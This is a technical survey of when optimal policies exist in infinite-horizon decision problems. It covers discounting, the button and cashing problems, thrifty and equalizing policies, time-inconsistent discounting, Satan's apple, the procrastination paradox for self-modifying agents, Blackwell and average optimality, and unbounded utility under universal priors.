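Discounting penalises delay, so it can rank actions wrongly when the goal is to reach a target eventually. Suppose one action reaches the target immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise never, while another leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step. The second action is better because it succeeds with probability 1. But if arrival gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first action is worth 0.99 and the second about 0.009. A discount factor of 0.99999 gives the correct ranking, but it too would fail if the probability of reaching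 the target at each step were low enough.

Long-run average reward can express both "eventually" and "never". However, Alur and colleagues show that no single reward rule with a finite number of internal states expresses "infinitely often" in every MDP. For example, a rule could give a reward of 1 each time X happens. One policy always makes X happen at every thousandth step. Another has a 0.99 probability of making X happen at every step and a 0.01 probability of never making it happen. The first policy is certain to make X happen infinitely often, but the second has a much higher average reward.

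They left open whether a reward rule tailored to the MDP's states and actions could work. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) credits Le and colleagues' 2024 paper with solving this problem for omega-regular goals, which include all LTL goals. Le and colleagues' method solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1, and the learned policies become optimal in the limit. The 2025 paper's method instead learns directly from average reward, for goals that an agent can still achieve after any finite beginning.

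Palasamudram and colleagues obtain a stronger result for "eventually" goals in finite MDPs. At stage k, their algorithm uses 2^(−k) as a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. It gathers enough samples to find a policy within 2^(−k) of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 2^(−k) if the bound is correct. If the smallest nonzero probability is 0.001, the bound is correct from stage 10 on. Since there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 2^(−k) is smaller than this gap, any of these policies within 2^(−k) of optimal must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some point on the algorithm outputs only optimal policies.

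This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because nobody can tell from the samples when that point has been reached. The proof also relies on a gap between the best and next-best policies. The one-attempt problem has no such gap, because the values 1 − 1/n come arbitrarily close to the supremum.

### Are real preferences continuous?

One reply to all these examples is that they are artificial because real agents' preferences are continuous. If that were so, every agent with finitely many actions and percepts would have an optimal policy. Its goal would also be PAC-learnable in finite MDPs, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They choose a number of steps that determines the utility to within ε/2, ignore everything later, and apply a known algorithm for problems of fixed length. Mennen calls continuity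 a "reasonable-seeming condition", but gives no argument that real preferences satisfy it.

A utility function is continuous if a program can read any history step by step and output its utility to any requested accuracy. The program must produce each approximation after reading finitely many steps, so all histories that share those steps have nearly the same utility. Yang and colleagues use this standard result. No program can compute the button utility in this way. Suppose a program reads 50 steps without a press and reports a utility within 0.25 of 0, the correct value for never pressing. It would report the same utility for the history with a press at step 51, where the correct value is 0.98.

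However, an agent can pursue a goal without being able to score infinite histories. Given the transition probabilities of a finite MDP, a planner can find the end components and use them to compute a policy that maximises the probability that X happens infinitely often, without evaluating any history. People can also want a species never to die out, and act on that wish, though they can never confirm that it has come true. The argument from computability therefore applies to agents that calculate utility by reading the history, but not to every agent with a goal.

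Replacing a discontinuous goal with a continuous one can also change what the agent should do. If we discount the button utility, pressing at step n is worth (1 − 1/n)γ^(n−1). An optimal time to press then exists, but it depends on the discount factor. It is step 32 for γ = 0.999 and step 317 for γ = 0.99999. For a "never" goal, continuity implies that sufficiently late violations hardly matter, which conflicts with wanting no violation at any time.

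The existence of an optimal policy does not require continuity in that case, because "never" goals are upper semicontinuous. The reply is needed mainly for goals such as "succeed eventually", where waiting can keep improving the agent's chances. A deadline makes such a goal continuous. In the one-attempt problem, the best chance of success is 0.999 by step 1,000 and 0.9999 by step 10,000, but the original goal gives no reason to choose either deadline.

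## Choosing one action at a time

An agent can choose a whole policy at the start, or it can choose one action at a time. If it chooses one action at a time, it may take the action that looks best at every step and still end up with the worst possible outcome, even when an optimal policy exists.

### Following the supremum

In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen considers an agent that computes the supremum of the expected utility achievable after each available action, then takes an action with the highest supremum. In the button problem, pressing at step n gives a utility of only 1 − 1/n, but the supremum after waiting is always 1, so the agent never presses and gets 0.

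Mennen proves that this agent does attain the supremum if utility is bounded and continuous in the sequence of actions. The agent's first action leaves the supremum unchanged, and so do its second and third. For every n, some policy therefore agrees with the agent for the first n steps and has a value within 1/n of the supremum. These policies converge to the agent's own policy, and by continuity their values converge to its value, which must then equal the supremum. (In Mennen's model the environment is an unknown program, and utility may depend on the program too. Continuity is needed only for each program separately, because the programs whose utilities are slow to converge have little total prior weight.)

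The last step of the proof needs only upper semicontinuity, so following the supremum also works for goals such as "never spill the chemical". But it can fail even when an optimal policy exists. If pressing the button yields 1 no matter when the agent presses it, pressing now and waiting both have a supremum of 1. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never presses it and gets 0, although pressing at once is optimal.

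When a problem has no optimal policy, Mennen's fallback is to choose an ε-optimal policy at the first step. This works only if the agent keeps to that policy. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent plans to press at step 200, for a utility of 0.995. If it chooses again at step 200, it can switch to a plan to press at step 400, which is also within 0.01 of the supremum. At step 400, it can switch to a plan to press at step 800 for the same reason. An agent that keeps postponing in this way never presses and gets 0, though each plan was ε-optimal when the agent made it.

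### Losing value at a step or in the limit

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found the exact condition for optimality in their book on gambling problems, *How to Gamble If You Must*. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated it in standard probability theory. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give a short proof for MDPs with non-negative rewards, even when they have infinitely many states and actions.

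Let V*(s) be the supremum of the values achievable from state s, and assume that it is finite. After t steps, add the discounted rewards collected so far to the best value still available:

Mₜ = γ⁰r₁ + γ¹r₂ + … + γ^(t−1)rₜ + γ^t V*(current state)

At the start, M₀ is simply V*. The expected value of Mₜ can never rise, because V* already allows for the best the agent could do. An action *conserves* V* if it keeps this expected value the same. Let Λ be the limit of the expected value of Mₜ as t grows. Then

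V* − V(π) = (V* − Λ) + (Λ − V(π))

and neither bracket can be negative. The first is the total value that the agent loses through its individual actions. The second is value that remains available at every step but that the agent never collects. A policy is *thrifty* if the first bracket is zero, which means that with probability 1 all its actions conserve V*. It is *equalizing* if the second bracket is zero, which means that the expected value of γ^t V*(current state) tends to 0. **A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing.**

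In the button problem, always waiting is thrifty because it loses nothing at any step, so Λ = 1, but it never collects the reward and loses the whole unit in the limit. Pressing at step 10 loses 0.1 at that step and collects the remaining 0.9, so it is equalizing but not thrifty. Pressing with probability 0.1 at each step is also equalizing, but it loses about 0.26 on average from early presses. No policy is both thrifty and equalizing, because pressing at step n always loses 1/n.

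The decomposition also explains why an agent with bounded rewards and geometric discounting can safely choose one action at a time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V* is never more than 1/(1 − γ), so γ^t V* tends to 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore equalizing, so an agent that conserves V* at every step is optimal.

Without discounting, another assumption must ensure that the agent collects the value. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study problems such as guiding an aircraft to its destination without a collision. Their existence theorem assumes compactness and continuity conditions, and also that every policy based on the current state and time eventually reaches either the target or the forbidden region. A policy of always waiting for a better moment, as in the button problem, violates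 this last assumption.

Karatzas and Sudderth write in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2010) that the condition of Dubins and Savage holds "in great generality". They compare it with two conditions common in economics: an Euler equation, which rules out gains from shifting consumption between neighbouring dates, and a transversality condition, which rules out, for example, saving for ever and never spending. Sudderth's earlier paper also covers ε-optimal policies, which Dubins and Savage had not treated. A policy is ε-optimal exactly when the two brackets add up to at most ε.

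### When the weights move with the agent

So far the agent's utility function has stayed the same, but an agent can also delay for ever because it weighs rewards differently as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the waiting problem described earlier, whose single reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. Their agent weighs the current reward and the next one equally and ignores all later ones.

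At step 1, the agent's best plan is to wait and take 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, the agent also considers the reward of 3/4 at step 3, so its best plan is to wait again. The agent delays forever and gets nothing. Unlike in the button problem, an optimal plan exists at every step, since only the current step and the next one count, but the agent never carries out the second half of the plan.

An agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.9 plans to take the reward at step 3, and it still prefers to do so when it gets there. Taking the reward then gives 3/4, while waiting one more step for 4/5 is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

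A discounting scheme is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal under the agent's present weights are also optimal under its later ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when the later weights for the remaining dates are a constant multiple of the original weights for those dates. If weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Under other such schemes, an agent's preference between two rewards can reverse as they draw near. For example, many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks.

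Weights can also depend on the date itself. An agent that values steps 1 to 10 equally and nothing later takes the reward of 10/11 at step 10, because its horizon does not move. Power discounting, which gives the reward at step t the weight t^(−β) with β > 1, is also consistent, but the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

Small inconsistencies cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as measured by the agent's first set of weights, by adding up how much the weights change from each step to the next. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 but looks only 44 steps ahead. Its window moves, as in the two-step example, but each reward that enters the window has a tiny weight, so the bound is only about 1% of the total weight.

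Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of inconsistent planning in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*. They used AIXIjs, a web platform for simulating general reinforcement learning agents. Their agent knew its environment and planned by tree search. At any time it could take a reward of 4, or take a different action for six steps and receive 1,000. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away had the weight 1/(1 + κd). The agent went for the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took the small one when κ was higher. At κ = 1.8, it planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then leave, but it never left. With power discounting, the agent was short-sighted at first and later switched to the large reward, and the experimenters found no inconsistency.

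Based on the reported numbers, discounting does not seem to have been the only cause of the delay. If the large reward is six steps away, leaving at once is worth 1,000/11.8 ≈ 85, while staying for one more step is worth 4 + 1,000/13.6 ≈ 78. An exact planner would leave, so the approximate tree search probably contributed to the delay. If the small reward were 15, exact planning would produce the same endless delay, because staying once would be worth about 89, more than either leaving at once or staying twice.

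One way to obtain consistency is to fix the weights at time zero and let the policy depend on the time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compared this approach with an earlier deep-learning method for hyperbolic discounting that ignored the time. The time-dependent method reached high returns faster and also did better on Atari games.

### An equilibrium between successive selves

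Economists call an agent *sophisticated* if it knows its weights will change, and so can plan around its later behaviour. They call it *naive* if it expects to follow its present plan. In the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a sophisticated agent plays a subgame perfect equilibrium of a game between its successive selves. Each self chooses one action and judges the result by its own weights. A policy is an equilibrium if, after every history, no self can do better by changing only its own action.

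Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists under the same assumptions as their theorem on optimal policies. They cut off all rewards after step T, so the game has a last relevant move, and reasoning backwards from that move gives an equilibrium. As T grows, these equilibria form a sequence of policies, and some subsequence converges because the space of policies is compact. Value is continuous, so if changing an action improved on the limit policy, it would also improve on the policies in the subsequence with a late enough cut-off. This is impossible because those policies are equilibria, so the limit is an equilibrium too.

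The two-step agent shows why the proof needs a subsequence. If the cut-off is at step 100, the self at step 100 takes the reward and the self at step 99 waits for it. The self at step 98 looks only as far as step 99, where it expects nothing, so it takes its own reward. The pattern continues backward, with selves at even steps taking the reward and those at odd steps waiting. Moving the cut-off to step 101 reverses the roles, so the full sequence of equilibria does not converge.

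These two patterns are the only equilibria of the infinite game. If odd-numbered selves take the reward, the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. If even-numbered selves do, it gets 2/3 at step 2, which the first self prefers. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could select this equilibrium because it moves first, but they regard the general problem of choosing among equilibria as unsolved and as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. In their slides, the economists select the equilibrium in which an indifferent self acts at once, but that rule doesn't help here because no self is indifferent.

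The original button problem doesn't even have an equilibrium. Suppose it did, with all selves sharing the same utility function. Each self can leave the choice to the next, so the value at any step would be at least the value at every later step. The self at step n can also press and get 1 − 1/n, so the value at any step would be at least 1 − 1/n for every later n. It would therefore have to be 1, which no policy achieves.

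### Binding oneself

Philosophers have asked whether an agent that ruins itself one step at a time is irrational. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses the question through a puzzle called Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them. If she takes finitely many, she keeps them and stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled, which she wants above all to avoid. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off also taking piece 1, since one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

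If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, the argument for taking everything fails. If there were finitely many complete plans, one would be best, and it would have to include every piece that is always worth taking. But no plan is best here, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and taking infinitely many pieces is disastrous. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she take some very large finite number.

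If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether her present choice affects her later ones. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, much as Mennen's agent fixes an ε-optimal policy. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot change what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

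Taking everything is thus an equilibrium between Eve's successive selves, and Eve can be ruined even if she correctly predicts her later choices. Mennen's agent, by contrast, goes wrong because it expects its later selves to press, and they never do.

Eve can also avoid ruin in equilibrium if her later choices can depend on her earlier ones. An example is the plan "take the first million pieces, then stop, but if I ever take another, take all the rest". She refuses piece 1,000,001 because taking it would lead to expulsion. The threat is credible because, once she expects to take all the rest, no single refusal can save her. The assumption of no influence rules this plan out.

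Such plans are fragile. Arntzenius and colleagues, crediting Jamie Dreier, note that if Eve has an independent chance of even 0.0000001 of taking each later piece by mistake, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. The same sort of error would help an agent that plans to always wait in the button problem. If it pressed the button by accident with that probability at each step, its expected utility would be above 0.99999.

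Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such agents suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. They reject norms that apply only to whole sequences of choices, because an agent faces one decision at a time and such a norm would give it no motive at any single decision. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) disputes this defence. On Meacham's reading, the defence relies on the principle that disasters don't count against a decision rule if they strike only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

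The disagreement is partly about what a decision rule is for. Eve's rule is adequate if a rule only has to select the best available action given what the agent will do later. But someone designing an agent cares more about the resulting policy, and can often give the agent the ability to commit that it lacks.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite its own program faces a related problem, because it must judge whether its successor will act well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse the *procrastination paradox*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its successor will either press the button or have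 proved that a later successor will. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

Pressing at once is an optimal policy here. In Dubins and Savage's terms, waiting conserves the value of 1, but always waiting is not equalizing. The agent trusts its successor instead of checking that someone will collect that value.

Fallenstein and Soares make the reasoning precise with an agent whose default action is pressing the button. It takes a different action only if it finds a formal proof that the alternative has at least as high an expected utility. To justify waiting, the agent must assume that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same formal theory, that theory must then contain the claim that everything it proves is true, which implies that it proves no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own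 consistency is inconsistent.

If the agent instead uses ordinary set theory, it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. But for the same reason it cannot justify harmless changes to its own program, a difficulty known as the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

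One partial solution uses a descending series of theories, each of which can prove that the next one down is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can hand over to a successor seven times. After that it has no weaker theory left to trust and must press the button. This prevents the agent from deferring forever, but it also limits how many times the agent can modify itself.

Another approach allows unlimited handovers but restricts which claims each agent accepts on trust. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of theories, all proving only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is right about any claim that something holds at every time, provided that a computation can check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but "Someone eventually presses the button" cannot, because no finite record can refute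 it.

With summable discounting, comparisons of expected utility can be written in the permitted form. To show that a new action is at least as good as the default, the agent proves an inequality for each cut-off. Each inequality covers only the steps up to the cut-off and adds the largest reward the new action could still earn later. The full comparison holds exactly when all these inequalities hold. Discounting also removes the reason to delay pressing the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing it now is worth 1 and pressing it later is worth at most 0.9.

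One could object that no real chain of successors is infinite, and a known last step does solve the problem, because the last agent has nobody to rely on and must press the button. Fallenstein and Soares concede that agents reasoning purely by formal proof are unrealistic. But they point out that almost the same paradox arises in a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, which uses probabilities instead of proofs.

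## Long-run averages, no discounting and unbounded utility

Discounting removes many reasons to delay, but it makes the distant future count for almost nothing. The designer of an agent meant to run indefinitely may want late rewards to count as much as early ones. The designer can maximise the long-run average reward, or look for a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such policies always exist in finite MDPs but may not exist in infinite ones.

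### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A policy's average reward over T steps is its expected total reward divided by T. The long-run average is the limit of this number as T grows, but the limit may not exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps, and so on. Each run is longer than everything before it, so the average keeps rising and falling, with its lows approaching 1/3 (the lower average) and its highs approaching 2/3 (the upper average).

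A policy is average optimal if its lower average is at least as high as every other policy's lower average. Tijms (1979), in *Semi-Markov decision processes with denumerable state space, unbounded one-step costs*, uses a stricter definition that requires the policy's lower average to be at least as high as every other policy's upper average.

The long-run average reward does not depend on the rewards from any finite initial period. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has the same average as one that earns 1 per step from the start. Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, distinguishes them. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is a threshold below 1 such that it is optimal for every discount factor between that threshold and 1. The first policy is not Blackwell optimal, because its discounted value is lower than the second's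 for every discount factor below 1.

### Finite decision processes

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, **some stationary deterministic policy is both Blackwell optimal and average optimal.** *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this classical theorem. In *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille show that Blackwell optimal policies may not exist when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

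The proof uses the fact that the discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or cross at finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies and starting states, so there is a last crossing, above which the ranking of the policies never changes. For every γ, one of these policies is optimal from all states, so the policy that is optimal just above the last crossing stays optimal for every larger γ below 1.

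For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.01 at every step. The first is worth 1 and the second 0.01/(1 − γ), so they are equal at γ = 0.99. Above that, the second action is better, and it also has the higher average reward.

A Blackwell optimal policy is also average optimal. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the long-run average as γ tends to 1. If another policy's lower average exceeded the Blackwell optimal policy's long-run average, that policy would also have a higher discounted value for γ close to 1, which contradicts Blackwell optimality.

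The threshold may be very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found processes with n states where 1/(1 − threshold) is of the order of 2^(n/3). Up to a constant factor, that is about 1,000 for 30 states and a million for 60. Anyone who knows an upper bound on the threshold can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving one discounted problem with γ above that bound, but the work required grows with 1/(1 − γ).

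The number of states alone does not bound the threshold away from 1. If the steady income is δ instead of 0.01, the threshold is 1 − δ, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues therefore assume integer rewards of limited size and transition probabilities with a common denominator.

Finitely many problems can share a discount factor because the largest of their thresholds is still below 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about sets of reasoning problems. Infinitely many problems may not share one. For example, steady incomes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have thresholds of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and no discount factor below 1 is above all of these thresholds.

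### Cashing in once, or climbing on

With infinitely many states, whether an average-optimal policy exists can depend on whether the agent can revise its earlier choices. In the first of two similar problems, the agent earns nothing until it cashes in. If it cashes in at step n, it earns 1 − 1/n per step forever. In the second, the agent starts at level 1. At level n, it can either stay for a step and earn 1 − 1/n, or earn nothing for a step and climb to level n + 1. Xia, Guo and Cao take the second problem from a textbook by Martin Puterman in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020).

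| Policy | Average when cashing in is final | Average when the agent can climb on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settle at n for ever | 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n |
| Never settle | 0 | 0 |
| Stay n steps at level n, then climb | Not possible | 1 |

In the cashing problem, as in the button problem, no policy attains the supremum of 1.

In the climbing problem, the policy in the last row attains it. By the time the agent leaves level k, it has taken k(k + 3)/2 steps and earned k(k − 1)/2, so its average is (k − 1)/(k + 3). This average is about 0.69 after 10 levels and 0.96 after 100, and it tends to 1. Climbing takes up an ever smaller share of the steps.

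A stationary deterministic policy cannot attain an average of 1. If it ever stays at a level n, it stays there for ever and averages 1 − 1/n. Otherwise it always climbs and averages 0. But a stationary policy that randomises can attain 1, as Ross points out in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* for a version with costs. At level n, it climbs with probability 1/n and otherwise stays, so it spends n steps there on average.

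*An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (Fisher and Ross, 1968) shows that stationary policies are not always enough, even if they may randomise. In the version that Ross describes, the agent receives a reward of −1 whenever it is at home, so longer trips away are better. At home and at each step of the outward journey, it has a probability of 1/2 of going straight back. After i successful steps it may try to enter shelter i. Both the attempt and each step inside the shelter have only a 2^(−i) probability of sending it home.

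If the agent always aims for shelter i, its trips last 3 − 2^(1−i) steps on average, or 2 steps for shelter 1, 2.5 for shelter 2 and about 2.94 for shelter 5. The average cost per step is the reciprocal of this length, so it approaches 1/3 as i grows. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities on every trip, so its average trip is shorter than 3 steps and its average cost stays above 1/3. A policy that uses shelter 1 for many trips, shelter 2 for many more, and so on achieves a long-run average cost of exactly 1/3. It must remember how far it has progressed through the shelters, because the state at home is the same after every trip, whereas in the climbing problem the state includes the level the agent has reached.

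Tijms cites other examples by Ross in which no stationary policy, randomised or not, even comes within ε of the best average.

### The best time to cash in under discounting

With a discount factor γ added to the cashing problem, cashing in at step n has the scaled value (1 − 1/n)γ^(n−1), the same as pressing the discounted button at that step. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies this value by γn²/(n² − 1), which is greater than 1 exactly when n² < 1/(1 − γ). The agent should therefore wait while this inequality holds, and steps n and n + 1 are tied if n² = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the best time is step 10 or 11, with a scaled value of about 0.82. For γ = 0.9999, it is step 100 or 101, with a value of about 0.98.

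The best time to cash in grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so any fixed time is too early for all discount factors close enough to 1. **No Blackwell optimal policy exists.** The discounted optima are still useful, since their long-run averages of about 0.9 and 0.99 approach the supremum, but the policies converge to "never cash in", which earns nothing. Hutter describes the same effect in the button problem, where an agent that maximises its average reward over a finite lifetime presses at the last step, so in the limit of an infinite lifetime it never presses.

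Policies that are optimal under discounting can also have a poor average cost for every γ. In an example from Ross, the agent pays 1 per step until it takes a holiday. After n payments, a holiday lets it pay nothing for n steps, but it then pays 2 per step for ever. The average cost is 1 if it never takes the holiday and 2 if it ever does. Under discounting, however, a late enough holiday is always better than none, because the higher payments come much later than the savings. For γ = 0.99, the best plan is to pay 1 per step for 138 steps, nothing for the next 138 and 2 per step after that. A higher γ only postpones the holiday, so every discount-optimal policy has twice the lowest possible average cost.

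Even a Blackwell optimal policy may not be average optimal when there are infinitely many states. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives an example with bounded rewards and finitely many actions.

### Conditions that restore average-optimal policies

One way to prove that an average-optimal policy exists is the *vanishing-discount* method, which solves the discounted problem and lets γ tend to 1. The discounted value usually has no finite limit. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (2025) uses the method and notes this difficulty. The remedy is to work with differences in value between states.

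Let V_γ(s) be the best discounted value from state s, choose a reference state s₀, and let h_γ(s) = V_γ(s) − V_γ(s₀). The Bellman equation then becomes

(1 − γ)V_γ(s₀) + h_γ(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ · E h_γ(next state)]

Ross assumes that, along some sequence of discount factors tending to 1, the differences stay between −N and N for all states. If there are countably many states, with finitely many actions in each, and rewards are bounded, a subsequence converges at every state. The limit satisfies the *average-optimality equation*

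g + h(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + E h(next state)]

If the agent always takes an action that attains this maximum, its expected reward at each step is g plus the expected fall in h. Over T steps, these falls total at most 2N in size, so the expected total reward is within 2N of gT and the average tends to g. Under any other policy, the expected reward at each step is at most g plus the expected fall in h, so even its upper average cannot exceed g. The maximising policy is therefore optimal in the stricter sense, and it is stationary and deterministic.

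*Recurrence* conditions guarantee that the differences stay bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, under the discount-optimal policies, the agent reaches s₀ from any state within N steps on average. Then the agent can gain or lose at most N by starting in another state instead of s₀. This holds with N = 1/α, for example, if every action in every state leads to s₀ with probability at least α. Ross shows that such a problem is equivalent to a discounted one. If a machine resets with probability 0.01 at every step whatever the agent does, we can leave out the resets and use a discount factor of 0.99 instead.

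The cashing problem violates these conditions because the agent can never undo its choice. At γ = 0.99, the value is 50 for an agent that has settled for 1/2 per step and 82 for one that has not yet cashed in. At γ = 0.9999 the values are 5,000 and about 9,800, and the difference grows without bound as γ approaches 1. In the example by Fisher and Ross, the agent always comes home eventually, but from shelter i this takes 2^i steps on average, so no single N works for all states. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The climbing problem also violates them, because the agent never comes back down, but it still has an optimal policy.

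Tijms compares ten recurrence conditions. One requires a finite set of states that the agent reaches from any starting state, under any stationary deterministic policy, with a fixed bound on the expected time. When costs can be unbounded, Federgruen, Hordijk and Tijms also require the expected cost before reaching such a set to be finite.

Xia and colleagues instead apply the compactness argument for discounted reward to stationary deterministic policies. With finitely many actions in each state, a best policy of this kind exists if the average reward is continuous in the policy. In a queue where long lines are rare under every policy, changing the policy only for very long lines has little effect on the average. Continuity fails in the climbing problem, where "settle at level n" converges to "always climb" as n grows, but its average approaches 1 while the average for "always climb" is 0.

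### When the total is infinite

Another option is to add up the rewards without discounting. If the total diverges upward, its value is +∞. A policy that earns 1 per step then has the same value as one that earns 2 per step, so both count as optimal, and ε-optimality has no meaning.

After T steps, the second policy's running total is ahead by T. The *overtaking* criterion generalises this comparison. Under it, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its expected total is at least as high, up to a vanishing error. But the lead can keep switching between two policies. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (1999) gives a process with no best policy under this criterion, even among stationary policies.

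In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes using the hyperreal numbers as a finer scale for infinite values. Ord represents an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the totals 1, 2, 3, …, which define an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Some comparisons remain unsettled, such as whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive. Its totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, and the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals, so Ord treats the sign as indeterminate.

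A finer scale does not create a best policy where none existed. In the cashing problem, cashing in at step 10 is worth 0.9ω − 8.1. Cashing in at step 100 is worth 0.99ω − 98.01, which is more because ω is infinite, and each later step is better. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) cites results by William Zame and Luc Lauwers that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of infinite outcomes either leaves some pairs unranked or has no finite description.

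### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

Expected utility can be infinite even if every outcome has a finite utility. Suppose pressing a button at step n is worth n. Pressing at any fixed step has a finite value, but the supremum of these values is infinite. A random policy that presses at step 2 with probability 1/2, step 4 with probability 1/4, step 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has expected utility 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so it attains this supremum. However, whatever step the agent draws, it would prefer to draw again.

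An agent may be unable to avoid uncertainty about its environment, and de Blanc shows that this uncertainty can give every policy an infinite or undefined expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and that some program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code. It also assumes that utility depends only on the sequence of percepts and is *computably unbounded*, meaning that for any given number, a program can certify from a finite beginning of some history that utility is above that number. If utility is computably unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is +∞ or undefined. If it is also computably unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

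The proof uses numbers B(n) that grow faster than any program can compute. B(n) is the largest output of any of the first n programs, ignoring those that never halt. The program that outputs B(n) can be turned into an environment that continues the agent's history with percepts worth at least B(n), whatever the agent does. This conversion is mechanical, so the environment's probability is at least 1/f(n) for some computable function f. B(n) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many n, so infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum, each a probability times a utility, are at least 1. The sum therefore cannot converge to a finite number. More experience doesn't fix this, because all these environments are consistent with whatever the agent has seen so far.

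*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an earlier and simpler version, concludes that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

With finitely many percepts, a continuous utility function is bounded because the space of histories is compact. Wyeth and Hutter require continuity when they define AIXI with a general utility function, so the theorem does not apply to their agent. It does apply to some discontinuous utilities, such as the number of steps before a light first comes on, or 0 if it never does. Once the light is on, a program can confirm the utility, however large.

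### Objections and ways out

De Blanc considers the premise that utility depends on percepts the most questionable, comparing it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. If utility depends on the world directly, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, and whether expected utility converges depends on the utility function. The theorem also doesn't apply to every uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a history is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has finite expected utility.

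The discussion post *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* raises another objection. It proposes a counterexample to the 2007 theorem that relies on choosing which hypotheses the agent considers. The theorem requires the agent to consider all computable functions consistent with its observations, so the example doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that the theorem depends on this requirement.

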